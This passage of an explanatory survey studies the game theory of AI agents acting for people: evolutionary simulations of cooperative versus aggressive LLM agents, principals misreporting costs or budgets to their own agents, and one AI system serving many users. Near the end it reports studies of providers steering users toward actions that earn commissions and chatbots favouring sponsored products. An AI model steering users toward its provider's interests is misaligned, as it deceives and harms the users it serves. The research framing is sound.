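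Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on its initial mix of agents. Based on the figures in the table, cooperative agents earn more once they make up about 22% of an agent's opponents.

To see which types would take over, Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 agents. In each step, all the agents played each other. The simulation then picked one agent, with better odds for higher earners, and replaced a random agent with a copy of it. This went on until only one type was left.

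When the three types started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs made no difference. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, they took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. The 66% comes from the agents in the table above. In that starting population, aggressive and cooperative agents both average a payoff of 1.94 per round, so neither type has an advantage and the outcome depends on chance.

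Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, a cooperative agent earned more than an aggressive one against a cooperative opponent. In nine of them, it also earned more against an aggressive opponent, so a principal would always do better to send the cooperative agent. The other three, all with Gemini models, had two equilibria, as in the table above.

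When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake, aggressive agents took over more often for every model and prompt. Starting from equal numbers, they accounted for 14% to 40% of takeovers, compared with 2% to 27% without errors. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressive agents because others can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. In both studies, asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy also tended to help aggressive agents.

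These results are encouraging but narrow. The agents met the same opponent 1,000 times, so retaliation had plenty of time to work. Users could choose only among three types, and nobody was searching for the strategy that would best exploit the rest.

Users who copy each other don't always do this well. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose agents played in groups of 4 or 64. Each user had a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users could see a peer's model, instruction and earnings, and were more likely to copy peers who earned more. In the larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and welfare was low.

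One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 points; if nobody does, each gets 1. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.5 to about 0.97 points. Players also see only how many others contributed, not who did, so they can't punish a particular defector. This makes it much harder to retaliate, which is how cooperative agents protected themselves in two-player matches.

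Higher stakes may also favour defectors. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses a model in which the chance of copying someone depends on the gap in payoffs, so multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as making users ten times as sensitive to them. In this model, four textbook strategies coexist almost at random when the stakes are tiny, but agents that always defect spread as the stakes rise. The calculation covers simple fixed rules rather than language models, so it is only a warning about what might happen with AI agents.

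Two other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the model and on luck. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language models with different personas played the repeated dilemma without communicating. A neutral persona was a stable end point in 86% of draws, but a rival persona was stable in 26%. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the better-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised their replacements. Cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those built on GPT-4o. Because the replacements wrote new strategies, the model's own tendencies could have caused the change without selection. The 12-agent simulations don't have this problem, because each copy keeps its parent's type.

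### What principals would have to know

The equilibria of an agent-choice game depend on the assumption that principals know their payoff from every pairing of agents. This assumption matters more in some games than in others. When the choice is between a caring and a selfish agent, A only needs to know that A's payoff is higher with the selfish one whichever agent B sends, so A doesn't have to guess B's choice.

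In the contract example, A could misjudge the payoffs quite badly and still choose the cheap model, which is better by at least 0.93 whatever B does. A much smaller error could change B's decision to add the tool. When A sends the cheap model, the tool raises B's payoff by only 0.05, little more than 1%. If B slightly underestimated the tool's value and left it out, the total payoff would rise to 8.47, so misjudging payoffs can lead principals out of a bad equilibrium as well as into one.

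Principals need the most information when they choose among 13 models. Alice's best model depends on Bob's, so she has to know the payoffs and predict his choice. Estimating the payoffs took tens of thousands of games, and real deals are unlikely to provide the same information. In their 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues point out that records of deals between AI agents are scarce and mostly proprietary. Such records also show only what people earned with the agents they sent, not what they would have earned with others. Even people who try two agents may not notice which is better. In Anthropic's bargaining experiment, 11 of 28 participants preferred their results with the weaker model.

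Users who copy others need less knowledge, but their choice depends on what they compare. When one of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents met a cooperative one, it earned 2.09 per round and its opponent earned 1.55. A user would keep the aggressive agent if they judged it by whether it beat its opponent, but would replace it if they could see that pairs of cooperative agents earn 3.00 each.

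## Misreporting your interests to your own agent

After choosing an agent, a principal still has to tell it what to aim for. Sellers state the lowest price they will accept, advertisers enter a budget, and firms enter their costs. A principal may gain by misreporting these numbers, even though the agent optimises for them, because a false number changes how the agent behaves and other agents may respond in ways that benefit the principal.

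### Paying managers to oversell

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain in a negotiation by delegating it to someone whose incentives differ from their own. Suppose A would sell a bicycle for $40 or more, B would pay up to $100, and their agents always settle on the midpoint between the two limits they receive. Honest limits lead to a price of $70. If A states a limit of $60 instead, the price rises to $80. But if A says $80 and B says $60, there is no deal, and together they lose the $60 surplus from the trade. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that people can choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly and warns that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus.

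John Vickers in 1985 and Steven Sklivas in 1987 applied Schelling's idea to firms whose owners hire managers, as did Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. In Fershtman and Judd's main model, two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. Each owner wants profit but pays the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the manager maximises

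revenue − α × cost.

When α is 0.8, the manager acts as if each unit cost 20% less than it does, and produces more than a profit-maximiser would. The extra output pushes down the price, so the rival's manager produces less, which benefits the first owner.

This works only if the rival's manager knows about the incentive or learns of it. Otherwise the rival's output doesn't change and the first firm merely produces too much, so an owner would want the contract to be public. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and argue that they would eventually learn them through repeated play.

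The result also relies on owners being unsure about demand when they write the contracts. If they knew exactly what demand would be, they could order their managers to produce a fixed quantity. A manager under such an order doesn't react to the rival manager's incentives, so the rival's owner gains nothing by distorting that manager's incentives. Ordinary profit-maximising output is then also an equilibrium.

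### Agents that minimise regret

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) replaces the managers with learning algorithms. Each user, or principal, first reports a parameter such as a unit cost to their own agent, and the agents then play the same game many times. The agents see each other's actions but not each other's instructions. Each agent calculates its payoffs from the reported parameter, while its user's payoffs depend on the true one.

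Each agent minimises regret, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. If an agent earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds and its best fixed action would have earned 1,000, its regret is 100, or 0.1 per round. As play goes on, the agent's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights, a common algorithm of this kind, gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight.

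Such an agent never tries to reward or punish another agent, so it doesn't play grim trigger or tit for tat. In the standard dilemma, each round it cooperates adds at least 1 point to its regret compared with always defecting, so it has to stop cooperating almost entirely.

When every agent has low regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no agent could do better by switching to one fixed action. Some games have many such patterns, and Kolumbus and Nisan prove that average play may then never converge, so they study games in which it must converge to a single Nash equilibrium. Their results may not apply to a language model prompted to negotiate a single sale, because the model may not have low regret and the other side's agent has no chance to learn.

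### Two firms that understate their costs

In Kolumbus and Nisan's main example, two firms make the same product at a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be the costs they report to their agents. Firm 1's agent maximises

q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − x₁),

so its best reply is q₁ = (1 − q₂ − x₁)/2. Combining this with the matching formula for firm 2 gives

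q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

If both report the truth, each firm produces 1/6 and the price is 2/3. Each earns 1/6 per unit, for a total profit of 1/36, or about 0.028.

If firm 1 reports 3/8 while firm 2 stays honest, firm 1's output rises to 1/4 and firm 2's falls to 1/8. The price drops to 5/8, but firm 1 sells enough extra units to earn 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, or about 0.031. Firm 2's profit falls to 1/64.

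All of firm 1's gain comes from firm 2's reaction. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, the price would be 7/12 and firm 1 would earn 1/48, less than it earned by reporting honestly. Firm 2's agent doesn't need to see the false report to react, because it learns from firm 1's output.

Firm 1 also has to stick to its report. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 1/8, firm 1 would earn more in the short run by telling its agent the truth and producing 3/16, for a profit of about 0.035. But firm 2's agent would then learn to expand again, so a principal who keeps correcting the agent's instructions loses the advantage of misreporting.

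Firm 2 can misreport too. A firm's most profitable report is (2 − x)/4, where x is the other firm's report, so 2/5 is the only report that is a best reply to itself. When both firms report 2/5, each produces 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each earns 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50, or 0.020.

Kolumbus and Nisan call this "a sort of a prisoners' dilemma". The qualification is fair, since the best false report depends on what the other firm reports, so no single report is dominant. But if the firms can choose only between 1/2 and 2/5, it is an exact prisoner's dilemma. Here are the profits, multiplied by 900 to give whole numbers:

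| | Firm 2 reports 1/2 | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reports 1/2** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Firm 1 reports 2/5** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

Fershtman and Judd's formulas give the same result for these numbers, so a false cost report has the same effect as a sales bonus. Each owner puts a weight of 0.8 on profit, which makes each manager act as if the cost were 2/5, and profits fall from 1/36 to 1/50.

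### Adding the customers

So far only the firms count. Kolumbus and Nisan note that the price falls but don't add up the customers' gains. The demand curve is enough to work them out. Customers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they pay, which is half the square of total output:

| | Price | Both firms' profits | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
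| Firms maximise joint profit | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Only one firm misreports (3/8) | 0.625 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.117 |
| Both report 2/5 | 0.600 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Price equals true cost | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If social welfare counts only the firms, the best attainable total is 0.063, and misreporting raises the welfare loss from 0.007 to 0.023. If it also counts customers, the best total is 0.125, and misreporting cuts the loss from 0.014 to 0.005. So the firms' dilemma benefits society as a whole, and making both firms report honestly would transfer money from customers to the firms and lower total welfare.

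Misreporting can lower the price even when the firms' costs differ. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any two-firm market with straight-line demand and constant unit costs, total output in the reporting equilibrium is at least as high as it would be if both firms reported honestly. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway or both firms have zero costs and so can't report lower ones.

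But when costs are far enough apart, only one firm suffers. Suppose firm 1's true cost is 0.3 and firm 2's is 0.6. Under honest reports, firm 1 earns 0.111 and firm 2 barely sells anything. In the reporting equilibrium, firm 1 claims a cost of 0.2, which drives firm 2 out of the market and raises firm 1's profit to 0.120. Customers still gain, because the price falls from 0.633 to 0.600. Firm 1 prefers this result to honest reporting, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

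More competitors weaken the incentive to misreport. Fershtman and Judd show that managers' incentives approach plain profit maximisation as the number of firms grows. With a true cost of 1/2 and the same demand, their model implies a perceived cost of 0.40 for two firms, about 0.46 for ten and 0.495 for a hundred.

The benefit to customers disappears if firms compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products. Each firm then wants its rival to charge more, and the rival will do so if the firm raises its own price. Fershtman and Judd find that owners in such markets penalise sales, which is like telling an agent that costs are higher than they are. For example, suppose each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Agents told the true cost charge 1.00 and earn their firms 0.250 each. In the reporting equilibrium, both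 firms claim a cost of about 0.57, charge 1.05 and earn 0.260. Customers pay more, even though the agents are not colluding.

### Games where lying helps both sides or neither

Misreporting can also help both users. The game below has the same incentives as another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, with A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
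| **A grabs** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Grabbing is dominant for A because it always gets A 1 more than sharing. B wants to invest only if A shares. With honest agents, A therefore grabs, B holds back, and each gets 2.

A can do better by overstating the 1 in the top left cell. If A reports it as 5, A's agent no longer has a dominant choice, and the reported game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which A's agent shares half the time and B's agent invests three quarters of the time. A's true average payoff rises to 3, and larger exaggerations bring it close to 3.5.

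B can respond by overstating the 3 in the same cell as just under 4. B's agent is then almost indifferent about investing when A shares, so A's agent has to share nearly all the time for the agents' choices to balance. The payoffs approach 3 for A and 4 for B, more than either got from honest reports. Kolumbus and Nisan call this an approximate equilibrium, because each user can always gain slightly more by pushing their report a little further.

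In the third class of games, the users have opposing interests, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Kolumbus and Nisan use a version with uneven stakes. If both users report honestly, they get 1/5 and 1/3 on average. If only the first user lies, by reporting a prize of 2 as 1, that user's payoff rises to 1/3. In equilibrium, however, both users lie. The first reports 3 instead of 2, the second reports 1/3 instead of 3, and their average payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that equilibrium payoffs in such two-by-two games always equal the payoffs from honest reporting.

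The two users could have done better together. If both had reported 1, they would have got 1/4 and 1/2. But the second user could then gain by reporting an even lower number, at the first user's expense, so this pair of reports isn't stable.

### Why one false report can't fix the standard dilemma

Kolumbus and Nisan's Theorem 1 states when a player, A, who has a dominant action gains by misreporting. Suppose A could publicly commit to an action before B responds. If A's best commitment would lead to a different outcome from honest play, A can gain from a false report, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. A can report payoffs that make the desired action dominant. A's agent will then learn to take that action every time, and B's agent will learn the best reply.

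In the sharing game, A's best commitment is to share, because B then invests. In the standard dilemma, committing to cooperate doesn't help A, because B's agent would still defect, and committing to defect gives A the same payoff as honest reporting.

The theorem gives conditions under which misreporting helps, but it doesn't by itself rule out gains in other cases. A short argument rules them out in the standard dilemma. If B is honest, B's agent learns to defect whatever A's agent does, and A can get at most 1 against a defector. In the quantity game, by contrast, firm 2's best output depends on firm 1's, so firm 1 can influence firm 2's output with a false report.

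Two false reports can achieve more than one, though not reliably. Suppose A and B both report the temptation payoff of 5 as 1.5. Each agent now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If both start by choosing at random, cooperating earns 1.5 on average by the reported payoffs and defecting earns 1.25, so the agents will tend to learn to cooperate, which gives A and B 3 each. However, B's agent would keep cooperating as long as A's did so more than 40% of the time. A could exploit this with a different false report and earn almost 4.2.

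Reporting the 5 as 2.9 would leave A much less to gain, because B's agent would cooperate only if A's agent cooperated more than about 91% of the time. But agents that start by choosing at random would then earn 1.95 on average by defecting and only 1.5 by cooperating, so they would learn to defect.

Principals who report their payoffs honestly can still influence the other side by choosing how fast their agents learn. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms in a prisoner's dilemma over prices. Their agents always shift gradually from high to low prices, but the firms also care about what they earn during the shift.

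In the standard table, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. If A's agent learns to defect sooner, B's agent has less to gain from defecting and learns more slowly, so A can exploit it for longer. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in this case each side always wants a faster agent. If there is a top speed, both sides choose it, and their agents reach mutual defection sooner.

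The reverse can happen when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In one example, defecting gains 2 against a defector and 1 against a cooperator, and a firm facing an agent with a learning speed of 1 does best if its own agent's speed is about 0.91. For some payoffs of this kind, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium and prices stay high for longer, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

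### Advertisers and their bidding agents

Online advertising already works much like these models. Advertisers enter a value, budget or target into a platform, and an agent bids for them in a long series of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) note in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that data from large ad auctions are consistent with low-regret bidding.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid their true value. But when two multiplicative-weights agents bid repeatedly, the one with the lower value soon loses every time. All its bids then earn nothing, so it stops learning, and many of its bids stay well below its value. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the winner paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

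This gives users a reason to exaggerate. Someone who values the item at 0.4 and honestly tells their agent so will keep losing to a rival who values it at 0.5. By reporting 1 instead, that user can win almost every time at an average price of about 0.27. The item then goes to the person who values it less, so total welfare, including the seller's revenue, falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per auction.

First-price auctions, where winners pay their own bid, have the opposite property. People who bid for themselves should bid less than their value, but Kolumbus and Nisan's agents learn to do this for their users. If the agents' bids settle down, the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the other's value, and neither user can gain noticeably by lying to their agent.

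However, which auction rewards honesty depends on the agent. Dube considers an agent that bids the value its user reports. With this agent, users do best by being honest in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. In a first-price auction, if a user values an item at 0.8 and reports that honestly, the agent bids 0.8 and the user makes no profit. If rival bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reporting 0.4 instead yields an average profit of 0.16.

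Dube proves in general that the most a principal can gain by lying to an agent is the gap between what the agent achieves after an honest report and the best it could achieve after any report. An agent that ignores its principal gives no reason to lie, but is of little use. The rule holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. In a single round of the quantity game, it therefore implies no gain from lying, because an agent that receives an honest report already produces the best quantity against a fixed rival. The rule can capture the gain from 1/36 to 1/32 only if one treats the whole course of learning as a single action.

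Misreporting can also shift money from the auctioneer to the bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan analysed a first-price auction for two advertising slots between two bidders with equal values. With honest reports, the bidders kept 69% of the total value. In the reporting equilibrium, where one bidder exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat, they kept 89%. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) found that users can also gain by letting their agents pay each other. In many games this makes all the players better off, but in auctions it can leave the auctioneer with little or no revenue.

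Real advertisers often report budgets instead of values. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that an advertiser maximizing value within a budget can gain by understating that budget, in both first-price and second-price auctions. In one example, an advertiser with a budget of 20 might win advertising slots worth 42.1. If it reports a budget of only 10, it is sure to win slots worth 72.1, because the agents settle on much lower bids for its rival. The advertiser has less reason to lie when competition for every slot is intense.

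In this example, the agents could also settle on the better result after an honest report. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) therefore proposes two tests of whether honest reporting is in an advertiser's interest, one comparing the worst outcome under each report and the other comparing the best. Understating the budget to 10 improves the advertiser's worst outcome but not its best.

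None of this shows how much welfare is lost when every advertiser reports strategically. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) finds no loss in first-price auctions for advertisers who want as much value as possible while earning at least a set rate of return, and who prefer to pay less only when the value is the same. Their reporting game has a single equilibrium, which achieves the best possible welfare.

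*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) allows for a much wider range of preferences. Advertisers choose budgets and maximum bids for agents that bid in first-price auctions. These instructions may be too simple to express what the advertisers want, so they can't always report their preferences truthfully. Feng and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of what advertisers would be willing to pay for the clicks they get. This includes what they pay the platform but not the welfare of the people who see the ads.

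They prove that if advertisers don't randomise, any equilibrium reaches at least half of the best attainable welfare, and that no better general guarantee is possible. If advertisers do randomise, or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee is a quarter on average. Advertisers can't easily crowd each other out completely, because the cost rises steeply with the share of clicks. Against a rival with a budget of 1, an advertiser needs a budget of 9 to get 90% of the clicks and 99 to get 99%.

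These guarantees still hold if advertisers can set only a budget. If they can set only a maximum bid, they have no protection against unexpectedly high spending, and the best attainable welfare can exceed what they reach by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers.

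## One AI system acting for many people

So far, A and B have each had their own agent. If both rely on the same AI system, it may weigh a loss to one of them against a gain to the other. Online advertising already comes close to this. Many advertisers leave their bidding to a demand-side platform, an intermediary that runs many campaigns at once. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Really Playing?* that one platform may bid for several advertisers that want the same slot.

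### How a system's share of users affects its choice

Suppose cooperating lowers a user's payoff by c and raises their partner's by b, where b is larger than c. Partners meet at random. An AI system with a share p of all users chooses for them to maximise their total payoff, but it can't tell which system a partner uses.

Each time the system has a user cooperate, that user loses c and the partner gains b. The partner is also one of the system's users with probability p, so the expected change in those users' total payoff is pb − c. The system therefore cooperates when pb > c.

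A system with market share p therefore acts like a caring agent that gives the other side's payoff a weight of p. It gives the payoff this weight because the other side may also be one of its users, so nobody has to choose to be generous.

If b is 3 and c is 1, a system cooperates once its share exceeds one third. With two systems, users get the following on average:

| Shares | Larger system's users | Smaller system's users | All users |
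|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60%, 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70%, 30% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 90%, 10% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The best attainable average is 2. Both systems cooperate in the first two rows. In the other rows, the smaller system defects, and its users get 1 more than the larger system's users, who each give up 1 to cooperate. More concentration can therefore lower welfare, as it does between the second and third rows. Too little concentration is worse still. Four systems with 25% each would all defect, and everyone would get 0.

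Two equal systems cooperate only if b is more than twice c. If b is 1.5 and c is 1, a system cooperates only if it acts for more than two thirds of all users, so two equal systems both defect.

Users who notice that the smaller system gets higher payoffs may switch to it. When b is 3, switching solves the problem, because the smaller system starts to cooperate once its share passes one third. When b is 1.5, switching makes things worse. A system that starts with 90% of users cooperates at first, but defects too once switching reduces its share to two thirds. Shaki and colleagues keep the shares fixed and leave switching to future work.

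### The general model

Shaki and colleagues' model allows any base game with finitely many roles, such as buyer and seller, and finitely many actions. A very large population of users fills each role, and users meet at random. Each user follows the instructions of exactly one system. The systems know each other's share of users in every role, and each maximises the total expected payoff of its own users.

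A system's share matters only if it has users on both sides of the game. Shaki and colleagues prove that if every system serves a single role, the possible outcomes of one-shot play are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. If one system advised every seller and another advised every buyer, both would still recommend defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

Their main claim about the prisoner's dilemma concerns two AI systems, one acting for a share p of the players in each role and the other for the remaining 1 − p. If both players cooperate, each gets X. If both defect, each gets Y. If only one cooperates, that player gets Z and the other gets 0, where 0 > X > Y > Z. They claim that for any such payoffs, if p is large enough, the larger system's users get a lower average payoff than the smaller system's users in every equilibrium.

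The proof relies on the fact that a system with nearly all the users nearly always plays against itself. Telling everyone to defect would give its users about Y each, while telling everyone to cooperate would give them about X, which is more. So the larger system never tells both roles to defect. The smaller system's users almost always meet the larger system's users, so the smaller system tells everyone to defect. Its users then do better than the larger system's users in both remaining cases. If the larger system has both roles cooperate, its users average close to X and the smaller system's users close to 0. If it has only one role cooperate, its users average close to Z/2 and the smaller system's users close to Y/2.

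Shaki and colleagues' numerical example subtracts 5 from every payoff in the standard table. In the standard table's units, a system with 90% of users has them all cooperate, and they average 2.7. The other system's users defect and average 4.6. The average over all users is 2.89, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated and 1 if everyone acted alone.

The claim leaves out how large p must be. In the simple case, p must be above c/b and 1 − p below it. In the standard table, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4, the same as for a caring agent's weight. A system with more than two thirds of users has them all cooperate whatever the other system does, and one with less than a quarter has them all defect. Once the larger share exceeds two thirds, the only equilibrium is the one in the example, where the larger system cooperates and the smaller one defects.

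Full cooperation is never a one-shot equilibrium between two systems in the standard table, because they can't both have more than two thirds of users. With equal shares, one equilibrium is for both systems to tell every seller to cooperate and every buyer to defect. The average payoff is 2.5, well above the 1 from mutual defection, but sellers get 0 and buyers get 5. A system that maximises its users' total payoff can therefore benefit half of them at the expense of the other half.

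Size can also be an advantage. In another of Shaki and colleagues' games, three players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize. The larger of two systems does better in every equilibrium of this game, because its users are more likely to be in the majority.

### When the systems meet repeatedly

If the same systems face each other repeatedly, many more outcomes are possible. Shaki and colleagues prove that if the systems give enough weight to future payoffs, they can get arbitrarily close to any feasible set of payoffs that gives each system more than it can guarantee itself. The systems' strategies then form an approximate equilibrium, in which no system can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

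With shares of 90% and 10% in the standard table, the larger system can guarantee its users 2.7 each and the smaller one can guarantee 1. Full cooperation gives everyone 3, which is more than either guarantee, so it meets the theorem's condition. The smaller system would have to give up the 4.6 that its users get from exploiting the larger one, and it would do so only under threat of punishment. If the larger system punished it by defecting, the larger system's own users would drop from 2.7 to 1. The theorem doesn't require punishment to be worthwhile for the punisher, so the smaller system might reasonably doubt the threat.

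With three or more systems, it is also hard to know which one to punish. Each system sees how people played but not which system advised them, so any rival could have caused a rise in defections. Shaki and colleagues solve this by having the systems review one system at a time. The system under review gives its users unusual instructions at random moments. If another system deviates at such a moment, the change in behaviour is larger than the reviewed system could have caused alone. This clears the reviewed system, and the review moves on to the next one. If unusual behaviour is too frequent but never that large, the others punish the reviewed system. This shows that cooperation is possible, but real providers would first have to agree on an elaborate protocol.

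### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents can also cooperate because they are alike, even if each cares only about its own principal. If two exact copies face the same choice in the standard table, they will both get 3 or both get 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and so favours cooperation. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, and recommends defection because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

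*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) avoids this dispute by analysing the principals' choice of agents. Each principal submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives a credible score of how much the two policies differ. In one example, each policy consists of a threshold and cooperates if the score is no higher than that threshold. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each principal gets 3 if both policies cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 4 and the other gets 0.

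If both principals choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. Suppose A lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect sometimes. The gap of 0.1 raises both scores, so A's policy defects 20% of the time and B's defects 10% of the time. A gains 0.2 from defecting more but loses 0.3 because B's policy cooperates less, so A's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Neither principal gains by changing their own threshold, and this result doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. However, the principals are also in equilibrium if both submit policies that always defect.

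Learning agents don't easily find the cooperative equilibrium by themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, in which the payoff is −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Without preparation, the networks generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was about −2.77.

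Language models sometimes respond to similarity without any such training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot dilemma. Eight of the nine essentially always defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and never at 100%.

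Kundu and colleagues model this as a belief that if one agent changes its choice, the other will make the same change with probability s. In the simple case, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating gives up c and expects to gain sb, so it switches when sb > c. In their version of the dilemma, a similarity s above 1/2 is enough, which matches this rule when b is twice c. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly shows that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium for learning agents if an agent's beliefs about its own choices are linked to its beliefs about others' choices.

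The conditions sb > c and pb > c have the same form, but s measures how alike two agents are and p measures the share of people who use one system. A system with a large share has to maximise its users' total payoff, and users on both sides have to follow its instructions. The users don't need to act alike, and in the equilibrium with equal shares they don't. Similar agents can belong to rival providers and serve only their own principals, but they need reliable information about their similarity and have to act on it. If 90% of people used the same model, but each copy maximised only its own user's payoff and took the other side's choice as given, every copy would defect.

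Agents that act alike don't necessarily cooperate, since they may both always defect. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made little difference.

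Similarity scores can also mislead agents. In Kundu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Anyone able to fake a score could exploit such an agent. With real scores based on how often two models agreed on moral questions or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection. They achieved less than 2% when the scores came from a hard knowledge test, on which their answers differed widely.

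### What the provider maximises

A large market share promotes cooperation only if the system maximises its users' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems typically aim to be useful to each user individually, but suggest that training on user feedback could push future systems towards maximising the total. This seems doubtful if the system is trained on one user's rating at a time. A seller's rating reflects the seller's own payoff, not the buyer's, so a system trained this way would tend to recommend defection however many users it had.

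Providers also have their own interests. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models handle conflicts of interest over advertising, and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models providers that steer users towards actions the providers prefer. Suppose a provider earns a commission f whenever a user defects, and values this income as much as its users' gains. Its system then cooperates only when pb > c + f. If b is 3 and both c and f are 1, the commission raises the share p needed for cooperation from one third to two thirds.

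Users can resist some kinds of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) stopped all twelve models it tested from favouring sponsored products. But it is harder to tell whether advice to cooperate is meant to benefit the user receiving it or the system's other users.

### Users who ignore the advice

Even if the system maximises its users' total, each user can gain by ignoring it. In the example with shares of 90% and 10%, a user of the larger system gets 2.7 by cooperating as instructed and 4.6 by defecting. One person's defection barely affects the total, but if everyone reasons this way, the original dilemma returns.

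Shaki and colleagues assume full compliance with the AI's advice, citing evidence that people often follow such advice even when it conflicts with their own judgement and interests. In one study, participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. But accepting a wrong answer by mistake is different from knowingly giving up money. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which following the algorithm's recommendations would have led to collusion. Many participants adopted the algorithm but then overrode it, especially when following it looked costly.

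An agent that acts automatically gives its user less chance to reconsider. The user can still switch to another provider or, if the system allows it, tell the agent to defect.

### Harm to people outside the count

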